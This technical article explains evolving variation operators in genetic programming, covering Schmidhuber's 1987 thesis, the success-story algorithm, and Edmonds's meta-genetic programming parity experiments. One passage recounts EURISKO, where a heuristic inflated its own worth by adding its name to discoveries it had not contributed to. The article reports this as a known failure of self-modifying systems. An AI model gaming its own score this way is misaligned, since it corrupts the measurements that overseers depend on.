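# Evolving the Variation Operators: Meta-Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution

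## What does it mean to evolve the variation operators?

Genetic programming (GP) searches for a computer program by selection and altered copying. The user specifies what the program should do, and the system generates hundreds or thousands of programs at random. It then repeatedly runs every program, selects the better ones, and makes altered copies of them for the next round. The procedures that turn one or more parent programs into a child are called variation operators. The two main ones are mutation, which changes part of one parent at random, and crossover, which joins pieces of two. In ordinary GP, a person writes these operators before the run starts, and they do not change during it.

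An operator is itself a program, though, so GP could be used to improve it too. Since Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis of 1987, a few researchers have tried to evolve the operators as well. Bruce Edmonds, at Manchester Metropolitan University, evolved operators in a separate population alongside the programs they alter, and called the method meta-genetic programming (MGP). Lee Spector, at Hampshire College, had every program build its own children, an approach called autoconstructive evolution. Both hoped that better ways of varying programs would lead to better programs sooner.

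### How an ordinary run works

GP usually stores a program as a tree. For example, the expression `(AND (OR a b) (NOT b))` has AND at its root, OR and NOT below it, and the inputs a and b as leaves. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) point out in *Genetic Programming* that the system has to treat programs as data when it cuts trees up and joins the pieces, and as code when it runs the result to find out what it does.

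The system scores a program by running it on fitness cases supplied by the user. Each case pairs a test input with its desired output, and the system calculates the program's fitness from its results on all the cases. For example, exclusive-or should output 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, which give four fitness cases, so the simplest fitness measure is the number of cases the program gets right, from 0 to 4.

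Many systems choose parents by tournament selection. The system draws a few programs at random and the fittest becomes a parent, so crossover, which needs two parents, takes two tournaments. Because only rank matters, a program that is far ahead gets no more children on average than one that is slightly ahead, and a mediocre program can still win if the others drawn are worse. Larger tournaments favor the fitter programs more strongly. In a population of 600 with tournaments of seven, the best program is drawn in about one tournament in 86 and wins each one it enters.

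With typical settings, crossover produces 90% or more of the children, mutation produces about 1%, and the rest are unchanged copies. The children form the next generation, and the run continues until a program passes every case or the budget runs out.

### One crossover in detail

Let P be the program above, `(AND (OR a b) (NOT b))`, and let Q be `(NOT (AND a b))`. As attempts at exclusive-or, each gets three of the four cases right.

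| a | b | Wanted | P | Q | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtree crossover, the usual kind, picks a random node in each tree. It then copies P and replaces the subtree at the chosen node with the chosen subtree from Q. If it picks the last b in P and `(AND a b)` in Q, the child is `(AND (OR a b) (NOT (AND a b)))`, which is exclusive-or and correct on all four cases.

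That was a lucky draw. P has six nodes and Q has four, so there are 24 ways to make the cut, and two of them produce the solution. Eight produce a child that scores three, as its parents do, though four of these are exact copies of P or Q. Eleven children score two and three score one. Although 14 of the 24 children score lower than their parents, all 24 run.

Another operator treats P as text and replaces one character with another. P is 22 characters long, including spaces, and uses 11 different characters, so there are 220 possible replacements. Only three produce an expression that still runs, by changing one input letter to the other, and none of these scores above three. With the same parent and fitness cases, this operator has no chance of progress, whereas the previous one had a fair chance.

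The field went through the same thing on a larger scale. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) recount in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* that R. M. Friedberg tried in the late 1950s to evolve programs by mutating their code, but found that the mutations effectively randomized what the programs did. John Koza succeeded in 1992 by recombining branches of program trees. Both systems used selection, but they differed in how they represented programs and how the operators acted on that representation.

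Koza's programs had what researchers call evolvability. Altenberg (1994) had already defined the word for GP, in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, as "the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any yet existing". For a single program or lineage, it makes more sense to require only the capacity to produce descendants better than itself. Altenberg also argued that nobody can judge an operator on its own, because the operator, the representation and the fitness function have to fit together so that the fitness of children correlates with the fitness of their parents. Subtree crossover might be excellent on one problem and close to useless on another, which is a large part of the case for not fixing the operator in advance.

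### A number, a choice, or a form

In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), Spector, McPhee and colleagues noted two motives for leaving more of an operator's design to evolution. Some researchers want to spare people the work of setting up a system for each new problem. Others hope that evolution will make these design decisions better than people do, and so solve problems that hard-coded systems cannot. The systems these researchers have built differ a good deal in what evolves.

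The most modest approaches evolve only a numerical setting and leave the mutation procedure as the programmer wrote it. For example, each individual may carry its own mutation rate and pass it on with small changes, so that rates that lead to good offspring spread. This is called self-adaptation. Evolution strategies, a family of methods for tuning lists of real numbers, have long set the size of their mutation steps this way.

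In other systems, people write several operators, and evolution settles how often each one acts or which individuals use which. The choice can matter. Harper and Blair (2006), in *A Self-Selecting Crossover Operator*, compare two crossovers for strings of bits: two-point crossover, which exchanges one continuous stretch, and uniform crossover, which decides separately at each position whether to exchange bits. Groups of bits that work together may well survive two-point crossover, but uniform crossover will almost certainly break them up unless the population has already become much alike. These systems still can't create an operator that people haven't supplied.

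Meta-genetic programming and autoconstructive evolution go further by evolving the form of the operator. The operator is a program of no fixed length, and any part of it can change during the run. Edmonds (2001) devised a small language for such operators in *Meta-Genetic Programming*. In this language, the graft in the example above takes three nodes: one that substitutes a piece of one tree into another, and two leaves that stand for the parents, each with a randomly chosen point. More complicated trees give operators that textbooks don't list. An operator can also be a single leaf that returns one of the parents unchanged.

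The drawback of this freedom is that the space of operator programs is endless and most of them are probably bad, whereas a mutation rate can only be too high or too low. Edmonds found that his method was sensitive to biases in the operator language, and for that reason called it much less robust than ordinary GP.

### Where the operators live

An evolving operator needs a score, or at least some way for selection to act on it, and the methods differ most in how they provide this. In the workshop talk *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, Spector and Moscovici (2017) compare three arrangements.

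One approach is to nest a whole GP run inside another. The outer population consists of operators, or of complete GP configurations, and the system scores each one by doing a full GP run with it and measuring how good the resulting programs are. This measures success over an entire run, which is what people care about, but it takes a lot of computation. With 600 programs and 50 generations, one inner run takes 30,000 program evaluations, so testing a hundred candidate operators once each takes three million evaluations for a single outer generation. One test per operator is not really enough either, because GP runs vary a lot by chance.

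Edmonds' arrangement avoids the inner runs. The programs that attempt the problem form the base population, the operators form a second population, and both evolve in the same run. Edmonds started by scoring each operator on the average proportional change in fitness between the programs that went into it and the program that came out. This score takes little extra computation and is available every generation, but it reflects only an operator's immediate results and can rank a useful operator too low. In the exclusive-or example, the 24 children of P and Q have an average fitness of 2.4, against 3 for their parents, so crossover would score about 0.8 even though it found the solution. An operator that copies a parent would score higher, at exactly 1.

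In autoconstructive evolution, each individual is a program that contains its own variation operator, with the code that builds children mixed in with the code that attempts the problem. Spector designed the Push language partly to make such programs easy to write and evolve. The child-building code is not scored separately. It spreads if the programs that contain it become parents and their children become parents in turn. This is second-order selection, in which a way of varying is selected through the success of the descendants it produces. Spector and colleagues consider this arrangement arguably more biological than the alternatives, since some of the machinery of variation also differs between organisms in nature. The feedback is slow, though, because a program with a high score still becomes a parent in the current generation even if its child-building code is hopeless, and the harm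 appears only in its descendants.

### How a run can go wrong

Any GP run can stop being useful, and evolving operators add new ways for that to happen. The worst is diversity collapse, in which the members of a population become so alike that selection has no effect. This can happen very quickly. For example, one program in a population of 600 might outscore all the others and always produce exact copies of itself as children. With tournaments of size k in a population of N, if the copies win every tournament they enter, their expected share after n generations is roughly 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(kⁿ). For tournaments of seven, that is 1% after one generation, 8% after two, 44% after three and 98% after four. In ordinary GP, the hand-written operators slow this down because they keep altering the copies. In an autoconstructive system, the copying program is itself the operator, so evolution stops once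 it has filled the population.

Wagner and Altenberg distinguish variation, the differences actually present in a population, from variability, its propensity to vary. Collapse is a loss of variation. A population with fixed operators can slowly recover from it, because mutation can still change identical programs. If the operators have evolved to only copy programs, the population has also lost its variability and can't recover without intervention from outside the run.

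Stagnation is a halt in improvement. It can occur even in a diverse population, when the operators keep producing new programs but no better ones. Researchers can't detect it by counting distinct programs, so they also have to track the best fitness over time.

Evolved operators can also cause bloat, which is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. An operator that grafts several pieces into every child makes programs much larger within a few generations, and this slowed some of Edmonds's runs considerably. Some growth was probably useful, though. Edmonds was working on parity, the extension of exclusive-or to more inputs, and when he sampled 50,000 random expressions, he found many more good solutions among the deeper ones.

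### Two expectations, and what would decide between them

The hope is that evolved operators will adapt to the problem. A hand-written crossover has to serve every problem and every stage of a run, while an evolved one could specialize. Theoretical biology offers some support for this. In a model, Draghi and Wagner (2008) found that mutants with lower evolvability are much less likely to invade a population of highly evolvable genotypes, so a good way of varying tends to persist once it is common. Van Belle and Ackley note that in the usual genetic algorithm, a genome has no direct control over evolvability except through its fitness. If the genome can also influence the distribution of its offspring, selection can act on that influence too.

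One worry is that selection will favour operators that stop producing useful variation. Most changes to a working program make it worse, so a lineage that changes little does well in the short term. Edmonds ran into this problem and had to discount copying operators heavily to stop them from quickly taking over. Altenberg's analysis suggests that even in ordinary GP, programs may shift from innovative to conservative code as a population matures.

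I would not lean too hard on the biological model as a reply... 

to that worry. It concerns populations that are already highly evolvable, whereas a run with evolving operators starts from random ones. Spector and colleagues make a similar point about their own earlier systems, which standard GP could outperform. They did not find this surprising: standard GP has competent operators from the first generation, and an autoconstructive system must discover them and then keep them. Nor do the two expectations exclude each other. Operators could speed up the early part of a run and stall the rest of it.

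To tell these outcomes apart fairly, a test must first give each method the same number of evaluations, rather than the same number of generations. Edmonds' populations held 600 programs and 200 operators, and he counted 800 evaluations per generation for MGP against 600 for ordinary GP, so over the same number of generations MGP would have used a third more evaluations. For nested runs, the count must include the evaluations in every inner run. Even equal evaluation counts can mislead when one method's programs bloat, because large programs take longer to run.

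A fair test also needs many runs. Edmonds made 14 runs of each kind, on one problem. A method that solves a problem in one run out of ten has a 23% chance of failing in all 14, and would then look no better than a method that never solves it.

Finally, an experiment needs a control with fixed, hand-written operators that have been carefully tuned. Everything else should be the same, including the representation, parent selection, population size and fitness cases. This is difficult because evolving operators often need other changes before they work at all. Spector and colleagues introduced a new genome format, a new way of selecting parents and a new constraint on offspring in one system, and wrote that they did not know which of these accounted for its better results. A further control would let the operators change at random, with no selection among them. If that did just as well, the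 benefit would come from having a variety of operators and not from evolving them.

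## What did Schmidhuber propose in 1987?

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), proposes two designs for a system that learns how to learn. Schmidhuber doubted hand-written learning methods because he thought learning takes a great many strategies, each suited to particular circumstances. To him, the obvious solution was to let the system learn the strategies too. It should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving a strategy is itself a problem that splits in two, and he did not want to stop "at the first meta-level".

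### Programs that change programs

One of the designs is meta-evolution, which evolves the procedures by which other programs evolve. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) described it as genetic programming applied to itself, with a meta-level, a meta-meta-level and so on. This description involves some hindsight, because he wrote about genetic algorithms in the 1987 abstract and did not use the term "genetic programming".

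In the exclusive-or example, a program at the bottom level takes the inputs a and b and returns a 0 or a 1. One level up, a program takes two of these programs, such as P and Q, and returns a child. Subtree crossover is a program of this kind. Two levels up, a program takes operators and returns a new operator. For example, it might take crossover and an operator that only copies, and return one that copies a parent half the time and crosses it with another parent the other half. To add a level, one starts a population of programs whose inputs and outputs are the programs of the level below. One can keep adding levels because every level consists of programs.

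Only programs at the bottom level, such as P, can be scored directly on fitness cases. Programs at higher levels have to be judged by what they produce. An operator is good if its children score well, and a program that makes operators is good if its operators are good. The number of evaluations needed rises quickly with each level. Suppose that, at each level, twenty offspring give a passable estimate of the worth of the program that made them. Then it takes 20 evaluations at the bottom to rate one operator, 400 to rate one operator-maker, and 8,000 to rate one program on the level above that.

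Scoring errors also affect higher levels. Crossover of P and Q ranks below plain copying when scored on its immediate results. A higher-level program that turned a copying operator into crossover would therefore seem harmful, and selection would tend to remove it.

### Where the levels end

Each level gets its variation from the level above, so the top level needs another source. Either a person writes a fixed operator for it, or some programs alter programs of their own kind.

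Fixing the operator at the top level moves the designer's choice further from the problem, so the choice may matter less. It may also be a worse choice, because people have some experience of crossing programs that solve problems but very little of crossing programs that rewrite other rewriting programs. Altenberg's point that an operator has to suit the representation applies at the top level as much as at the bottom.

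A loop removes the need for a top operator, but a person still writes the language, the selection rule and the first programs. A bad change can also do more damage in a loop, because a program that damages the operators also damages the means of repairing them. Schmidhuber still preferred the loop. Feeding some initial strategies back onto themselves, so that better ones could evolve, seemed to him "the only approach to achieve meta-capacity". The system would need a representation that let it inspect and change all of its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure to keep the result useful in its environment. Edmonds later tried such a loop, with operators that act on their own population.

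### EURISKO

Schmidhuber named two earlier learning programs, EURISKO and CYRANO, among his sources of ideas. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat had developed by the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising new concepts. It stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so one heuristic could edit another. Each heuristic also had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

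Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly climbed almost to the top of this scale, although he couldn't at first see why. He found that it looked for discoveries with a high worth and added its own name to the list of their discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. The loop made this possible because heuristics could edit the record of credit like any other data. In a system that can alter itself this freely, a component can raise its score by editing it, which may well be easier than doing better work.

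### PSALMs and the bucket brigade

The other design in the thesis is an attempt at the loop. Schmidhuber called it a prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanism, or PSALM, and based it on ideas from neural networks, associative networks and genetic algorithms. He later described its purpose as maximizing payoff, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. The system acts, occasionally receives a reward, and has to work out which of its actions led to the reward.

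The bibliographic record of Schmidhuber's thesis (1987) lists the bucket brigade among its keywords. This is John Holland's method for passing reward back along a chain of rules. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rule that acted just before it and made its action possible, and the last rule in the chain receives the external reward.

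For example, suppose rule A always acts before rule B, both start with a strength of 100, each bids a tenth of its strength, and B then earns a reward of 50. On the first pass, A gives up 10 and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100, while B rises to 140. On the second pass, B bids 14 and A rises to 104, so the credit has moved back one step. In a chain of ten rules, the first rule would gain nothing until the tenth pass.

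This scheme is attractive for a self-referential system because a rule that changes other rules could receive credit in the same way as a rule that acts on the world, with no separate score for each level. However, a rule that changes other rules would usually come early in the chain, so its credit would take a long time to arrive.

Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and put pressure on it to organize itself. He obtained a few empirical results, but wrote that they were not suited to showing concrete cases of self-reference. His computers were too weak to make such cases likely within a reasonable time. He described the thesis as inspirational rather than as a practical guide. The implementation belongs to the PSALM side of the work. He mentions no experiment with the levels of meta-evolution in the abstract or in his 2020 account, so these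 levels are best regarded as a design.

In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" and contrasts it with I. J. Good's informal 1965 remarks on an intelligence explosion. He also describes PSALMs as a first kind of meta-reinforcement learning. In 1987, Dickmanns, Schmidhuber and Winklhofer also wrote a technical report on a genetic algorithm in Prolog (Langdon, *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for D Dickmanns*). Schmidhuber thinks it was the first paper on GP for programs of unlimited size in a universal language, meaning one that can express any computation.

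"Design" is a fair word for what the thesis contains, but Schmidhuber's claim that it was the first is harder to accept as it stands. EURISKO, which he credited, had already run with heuristics that edited heuristics. His claim would have to be based on something narrower, such as the unlimited number of levels.

### Keeping only the changes that pay

By 1994 Schmidhuber was critical of evolutionary search itself. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), he gave random mutation and crossover as examples of "dumb", non-adaptive strategies. He also considered it unrealistic to assume that a learner can repeat its trials exactly, and wanted the time spent on learning to count against the learner. Meta-evolution addresses his objection to fixed operators but does less well on the other two, because it needs many trials to score an operator, and those trials take most of the computing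 time.

His alternative is a single system that runs once, without being reset, and has neither a population nor separate levels. Its memory includes program cells, each with a probability for every possible instruction. To act, the system draws an instruction from the probabilities of the current cell, draws any arguments from the cells after it, and executes the result if the syntax is valid. Most instructions are ordinary, such as adding two numbers, jumping to another cell or acting on the environment, but two change the probabilities. For example, one of these two can raise an instruction's probability in a cell from 0.1 to 0.55 by halving the probabilities of all the others in that cell.

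The system can group such changes into a self-modification program, and it determines where the program ends. It draws these programs from the same probabilities that they alter, so each program affects which later ones are likely. At first the self-modifications are highly random and most are presumably useless, so the outcome depends heavily on which ones the system keeps.

The rule for keeping them became known as the success-story algorithm, and Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering published on it in the journal *Machine Learning* in 1997. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times at which the surviving self-modifications began. As Schmidhuber writes it, the rule requires that

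R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward per step since the earliest surviving change must exceed the average over the system's whole life, and the average since each later change must exceed the average since the one before it. The system saves the old probabilities on a stack before each change and restores them if the change no longer meets this condition.

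Suppose a system made changes at steps 200, 600 and 900, when its total reward was 20, 100 and 176. At step 1,000 the total is 200.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| Step 200 | 180 | 800 | 0.225 |
| Step 600 | 100 | 400 | 0.250 |
| Step 900 | 24 | 100 | 0.240 |

The change at step 900 fails. Its average of 0.240 is above the lifetime average, and above the average since step 200, but below the average since step 600. The system undoes it and keeps the other two. Now suppose that rewards become scarce, and the system collects only 40 over the next 400 steps. At step 1,400 the averages are 0.171 over its whole life, 0.183 since step 200 and 0.175 since step 600, so it undoes the change at step 600 as well. No change ever becomes permanent. (The 1994 system applies the test after every instruction,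 except while a self-modification program is running, but two tests are enough to show how it works.)

This addresses the problem of rewarding the higher levels. A change that brings in no reward directly can still survive if it makes good later changes more likely, because its average includes all the reward from those later changes. The system doesn't need 8,000 evaluations, or even a decision about which level a change belongs to. The step count also includes the time spent computing and testing changes, so a change that takes a long time to compute has to bring in enough extra reward to make up for it.

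The test's weakness is that it relies only on the timing of rewards. In the example, rewards may have become scarce after step 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the change at step 600, in which case the system removed that change without good reason. If rewards happened to become steadily more frequent because of the environment, useless changes would pass the test. A single system can compare itself only with its own past, whereas a population has some protection against this problem because selection compares its members on the same fitness cases.

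Schmidhuber also left some parts of the system fixed. The test is unmodifiable, so a self-modification program can't assign itself a passing result, as EURISKO's heuristic in effect did. The two special instructions have no effect if they would push any probability below a small minimum. The system therefore never loses the ability to produce a given instruction, whereas a population whose operators only copy can't regain what it has lost. The regress of levels thus ends in a fixed test rather than a fixed operator.

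Schmidhuber acknowledged that such a test gives only statistical evidence and doesn't guarantee that the self-improvements are the best available. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code once it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Requiring a proof is a much stronger condition, but the machine must start with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its goal, and useful proofs about programs are hard to find. Some recent language-model systems are named after the Gödel machine but test their changes instead of proving them useful.

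### Did the self-changes help?

Schmidhuber reports a 1997 experiment in which two agents used the success-story algorithm in an environment with two doors and two keys. The first agent to reach the southeast received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. Trials took 300,000 steps at first but eventually only 5,000, an improvement he attributes to recursive self-modifications alone.

The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence that the agents became better at learning. A few lucky changes that made useful moves more likely would shorten the trials without affecting how the agents made later changes. Schmidhuber's design doesn't explicitly distinguish learning from learning to learn, and neither does a single count of steps per trial. A better test would compare these agents with others that change their probabilities by a fixed, hand-written rule. The result is also harder to interpret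 with two learners, because each agent's reward depends partly on what the other has learned.

His later Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, introduced in 2002, is a clearer case. It works through problems in sequence and can reuse its earlier solutions. It searches systematically through possible programs and gives more time to the more probable ones, so it finds a program sooner if that program's probability is raised. Schmidhuber first gave it thirty tasks involving strings with some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It then worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another. After about four days, it had a program that solved the puzzle for every size up to 30 disks.

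That program begins with a short piece of code that raises the probability of the instructions in an earlier solution to the string tasks, without moving any disks. The system then draws the rest of the program from the altered probabilities. Schmidhuber calculates that the whole program had a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹¹, and that without the opening code the rest would have had a probability of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. He puts the speedup at a factor of 1,000.

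The benefit of changing the search is easy to isolate here, because one can calculate the odds without the change. But this is only one program, examined after it had succeeded, and the string tasks may have been unusually good preparation for a puzzle with a recursive solution. A person also supplied the instruction that raises probabilities. The program's opening changed the odds for the rest of it, but not the procedure the system uses to search for such openings.

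## What happens when operators evolve in a population of their own?

Edmonds ran a version of a system that Schmidhuber had only designed. It had one evolving population of operators above the base population and a small fixed set of operators above that. Edmonds first described the method in a January 1998 report and revised it for the 2001 paper. The two versions differ in ways that affect how much to trust the results.

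### Operators as trees

An MGP operator takes two parent programs, each with one node chosen at random. The operator is itself a tree, and its nodes pass along pairs, each consisting of a program tree and a selected node in it. Each leaf supplies a pair, each inner node turns one or two pairs into a new one, and the tree in the root's output is the child. The operation names treat a program's root as its bottom, so "up" means toward the leaves.

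| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| `rand1`, `rand2` | The first or second parent, with its randomly chosen node selected |
| `bott1`, `bott2` | The first or second parent, with its root selected |
| `up1`, `up2` | The same tree, with the selection one step further along the first or second branch |
| `down` | The same tree, with the selection one step closer to the root |
| `top` | Only the subtree at the selected node, with its own root selected |
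| `subs` | The second tree, with the first tree's selected subtree in place of its own |

If a move is impossible, such as going up from a leaf, the selection stays where it was. Edmonds also included `down1`, an exact duplicate of `down`. Two moves go up, toward the leaves, so with only one move down, random operators would have tended to drift in that direction.

The two programs from the exclusive-or example can serve as parents, with Q, `(NOT (AND a b))`, first and P, `(AND (OR a b) (NOT b))`, second. The operator `(subs rand1 rand2)` puts a random piece of Q at a random place in P. If the random nodes are `(AND a b)` in Q and the last `b` in P, the child computes exclusive-or. The operator performs half of a traditional crossover, which would also put the piece from P into Q to produce a second child.

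The operator `(subs (up1 bott1) (up1 (up2 bott2)))` makes the same graft without any random choice. On the first parent, `bott1` selects the root of Q and `up1` moves the selection to `(AND a b)`. On the second, `bott2` selects the root of P, `up2` moves the selection to `(NOT b)`, and `up1` moves it to b. Then `subs` replaces b with `(AND a b)`.

From these parents, this operator produces exclusive-or every time, while half a crossover produces it in two of 24 possible draws. The operator may be useless with other parents. If the first is `(AND a b)` and the second is `(OR a b)`, it returns `(OR a a)`, which is equivalent to `a`. Such an operator suits a population whose programs tend to have useful pieces in the same places, and this is the sort of specialization we would hope to get from evolving operators.

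Edmonds pointed out that a richer language could express quite different operators. With nodes for conditions and for testing whether two trees are equal, an operator could take "A implies B" and "A" as parents and return "B". Its children would be logical deductions from the previous generation.

### Why the first trials failed

The first trials of MGP failed because the base population lost its variety too quickly. To investigate, Edmonds generated 200 random operators of depth 5 and applied each to 50 pairs of parents from a population of 10,000 random programs of depth 7. He chose parents with probability proportional to fitness. The problem was three-input even parity, in which a program should output 1 when an even number of inputs are 1. The eight possible combinations of inputs were the fitness cases.

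Mean fitness rose from 4.01 to 4.06, while its standard deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The average maximum depth fell from 7 to 6.15. A program that always outputs 0 gets four cases right, so the population was no better than guessing before or after.

Even the small rise in the mean came from selection, not from the operators. Choosing parents in proportion to fitness raises the expected mean by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.64²/4.01, or about 0.10. Selection followed by plain copying would therefore have given about 4.11, and the operators lost roughly half of that gain. The fall in the standard deviation is more worrying. If it fell by the same proportion every generation, it would halve in about seven generations.

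Of the 200 operators, 59 only copied. Among the others, those that combined parts of both parents did worse on average than those that used only one parent. For each part of the language, Edmonds then compared the operators that contained it with those that did not. In the table below, the fitness columns show how far each group was from the average operator, in standard deviations. The spread columns show the change in the standard deviation of fitness from parents to children, with 1 meaning no change.

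| Part | Fitness, with | Fitness, without | Spread, with | Spread, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rand1` and `rand2` | −0.16 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| `top` | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| `subs` | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| `bott1` and `bott2` | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The random leaves and `top` coincided with a clear loss of spread. The loss makes sense for `top`, which discards everything outside the selected subtree. This probably also explains why the programs became shallower.

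Operators that contained `subs` had the worst fitness score in the table, but `subs` made almost no difference to the spread. It is the only part that can combine two programs, so selection based only on the change in fitness would tend to remove it, and recombination with it.

### The trouble with scoring an operator by its average

The operators equivalent to half a crossover showed the same problem. They multiplied fitness by 0.98 on average, worse than the average operator, but preserved variety well. Edmonds concluded that an operator's average short-term gain may matter less than whether it occasionally produces a much better program, provided that variety survives.

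This makes sense because an average counts every child equally, whereas selection discards most of the bad ones. Suppose an operator multiplies fitness by 0.98 99% of the time and by 1.5 the other 1%. Its average multiplier is 0.985, which is worse than the 1 of plain copying. But in 50 uses it has about a 40% chance of producing at least one child 50% fitter than its parents, which selection can then build on.

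The average is also hard to measure. In the diagnostic experiment, the standard deviation of fitness was about 16% of the mean. If the effect of a graft varies by a similar amount between pairs of parents, the average over 50 pairs has a standard error of about 2%, which is as large as the loss attributed to half a crossover. In the later MGP runs, 200 operators produced 600 children per generation, an average of three each, so a single generation provides very little information about any one operator.

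An operator's score also depends on when it acts. Almost any change to a random program is harmless, but most changes to a good one do damage. The same graft could therefore score close to 1 early in a run and well below 1 later.

Edmonds suggested also scoring operators on criteria such as how much variety they preserve, how much they enlarge programs, and whether they occasionally produce a sharp rise in fitness. These seem sensible, but someone would have to decide how to weight them. Rare sharp rises are also even harder to measure than averages, because an operator that produces one in a hundred uses will usually have produced none after nine.

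### The repairs

Edmonds began by removing `top`, `rand1` and `rand2` from the language. This preserved the variety of the base population, but it also prevented MGP from discovering ordinary subtree crossover, because no operator in the remaining language can make a random choice. Every evolved operator follows a fixed route from the root of each parent, like the second operator in the example above. The only randomness left is in the choice of parents and operators, and in how the operators themselves vary.

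He then made each operator's score a running average over three generations, or about nine children on the figures above. New operators started with a score of 1, which was generous, since most operators that had any effect scored less. He also heavily reduced the scores of operators that had no effect on fitness.

The last repair was selection by rank, which was needed because the operators' fitness scores were so close together. Ranking greatly magnified these small differences. Edmonds also thought stronger selection was viable in the base population, because the new operator language introduced more variation there.

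Edmonds did not have to write the operators, but he had to adjust the language they were written in, how they were scored and the strength of selection until the method worked. MGP might still save labor if the same settings suited many problems, but he tested them on only one.

### The parity test

Edmonds's main test was four-input odd parity, in which a program should output 1 when one or three of its inputs are 1. There are 16 fitness cases, and the scores give selection little guidance. Changing any single input always changes the correct output, so a program that ignores even one input gets exactly eight cases right. A program that computes the parity of three inputs perfectly therefore scores the same as one that always outputs 0.

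Programs could use only AND, OR and NOT. One way to solve the problem is to compose exclusive-or with itself. The exclusive-or solution from the earlier example has eight nodes, four of them leaves. Replacing each leaf with another eight-node exclusive-or, either of a and b or of c and d, gives four-input parity in 36 nodes. Small expressions that compute parity are very rare, and Edmonds described parity as almost maximally rare among reasonably shallow expressions.

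Both methods started with 600 random programs of depth 7. Fitness was the number of correct cases minus a depth penalty of at most 1. MGP also started with 200 random operators of depth 6. A fixed set of nine half-crossovers and one copying operator, all equally weighted, varied these 200 operators and their descendants. The operator population was an ordinary GP population whose programs were operators.

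The best MGP run found a perfect solution after 36 generations, or 28,800 evaluations. The best GP run took 93 generations, or 55,800 evaluations. Edmonds reported running times of 1,050 minutes for MGP and 2,380 for GP on the same type of workstation. The best MGP run was roughly twice as fast in both evaluations and running time.

This comparison uses only the best of 14 runs of each method, which shows how fast a method can be when things go well but not how long a typical run takes or how many runs fail. Chance alone can also produce a large gap between two best runs. If the methods were equally good and every run had the same small chance of success at each evaluation, the two best runs would differ by a factor of at least 1.94 about two times in three. That model exaggerates the effect of chance, since real runs need some time before they can succeed, but a factor of two is still weak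 evidence.

Edmonds also used different selection rules for the two methods: ranking for MGP, and selection proportional to a shifted fitness for GP, because GP did worse under ranking. This was fair in that each method got a rule that suited it, but it leaves open whether MGP's early speed came from evolved operators or from stronger selection acting on more varied programs. A run with random, unselected operators in the same language, under the same ranking, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

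The two versions of the paper show how misleading best runs can be. In 1998, Edmonds made six runs of each kind and reported the same best results, of 36 and 93 generations, which he called typical. He thought that GP did better at the start but that MGP largely avoided GP's characteristic flattening out. In 2001, with 14 runs of each, he described nearly the opposite. MGP climbed almost in a straight line and then stopped, while GP improved more and more slowly but never stopped completely.

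### The halt

So MGP appears to have been a greedy search that improved quickly at first and then got stuck. Edmonds still saw potential in the fast early improvement, and conjectured that MGP might be useful as a slightly greedy method for difficult problems. For a user with a fixed budget, its value would depend on how good the solution is when improvement stops, since a run that stops at 14 correct cases out of 16 has not solved parity.

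Part of the trouble was that operators with several `subs` nodes made programs grow quickly. If an operator replaces two leaves of one parent with whole copies of parents of the same size, the child is about three times as large as each parent. Five generations of this would make programs about 243 times as large. Ordinary GP also enlarges programs, but more gradually and with less added computation.

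Limiting depth, the obvious remedy, made MGP's search ineffective once programs reached the limit, which took about 30 generations with a soft limit of 10. Edmonds thought the limit probably disrupted the evolved operators. By then, selection had presumably favored operators that insert large pieces, and the limit left little room for them to do so.

He also counted how often each part of the language occurred in the operator population during a run. When the search stopped being effective, `up1`, `up2` and `down` became much rarer, and the population settled on combinations of `subs`, `bott1` and `bott2`, which can only copy a parent. Both `bott1` and `bott2` select the root, so `subs` replaces one whole parent with another, and nesting more of them still returns a whole parent. The discount on copying operators was evidently not enough to keep them out once the alternatives had stopped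 working.

A population in this state could have trouble recovering even if someone lifted the limit, because the fixed operators above it only copy and regraft existing pieces. If `up1` and `up2` disappeared completely, no later operator could contain them.

In the 1998 version, Edmonds said that he had needed to limit depth to 15 in the MGP runs because of the growth problem. In a separate run with a limit of 14, the search stopped being effective after about 40 generations. One extra level seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. The best run finished at generation 36, so it may have found its solution before the limit made the search ineffective.

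Edmonds proposed letting an operator act partially when its full result would be too deep, and looking for ways to shorten programs without greatly reducing their fitness or variety. He also sketched a system in which fixed and evolving operators act on the base population together. Ordinary crossover would then remain available if the evolved operators degenerated into copying. One could also measure the evolved operators' usefulness directly by counting how many of the best children came from each source.

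### Recombination for programs without an obvious crossover

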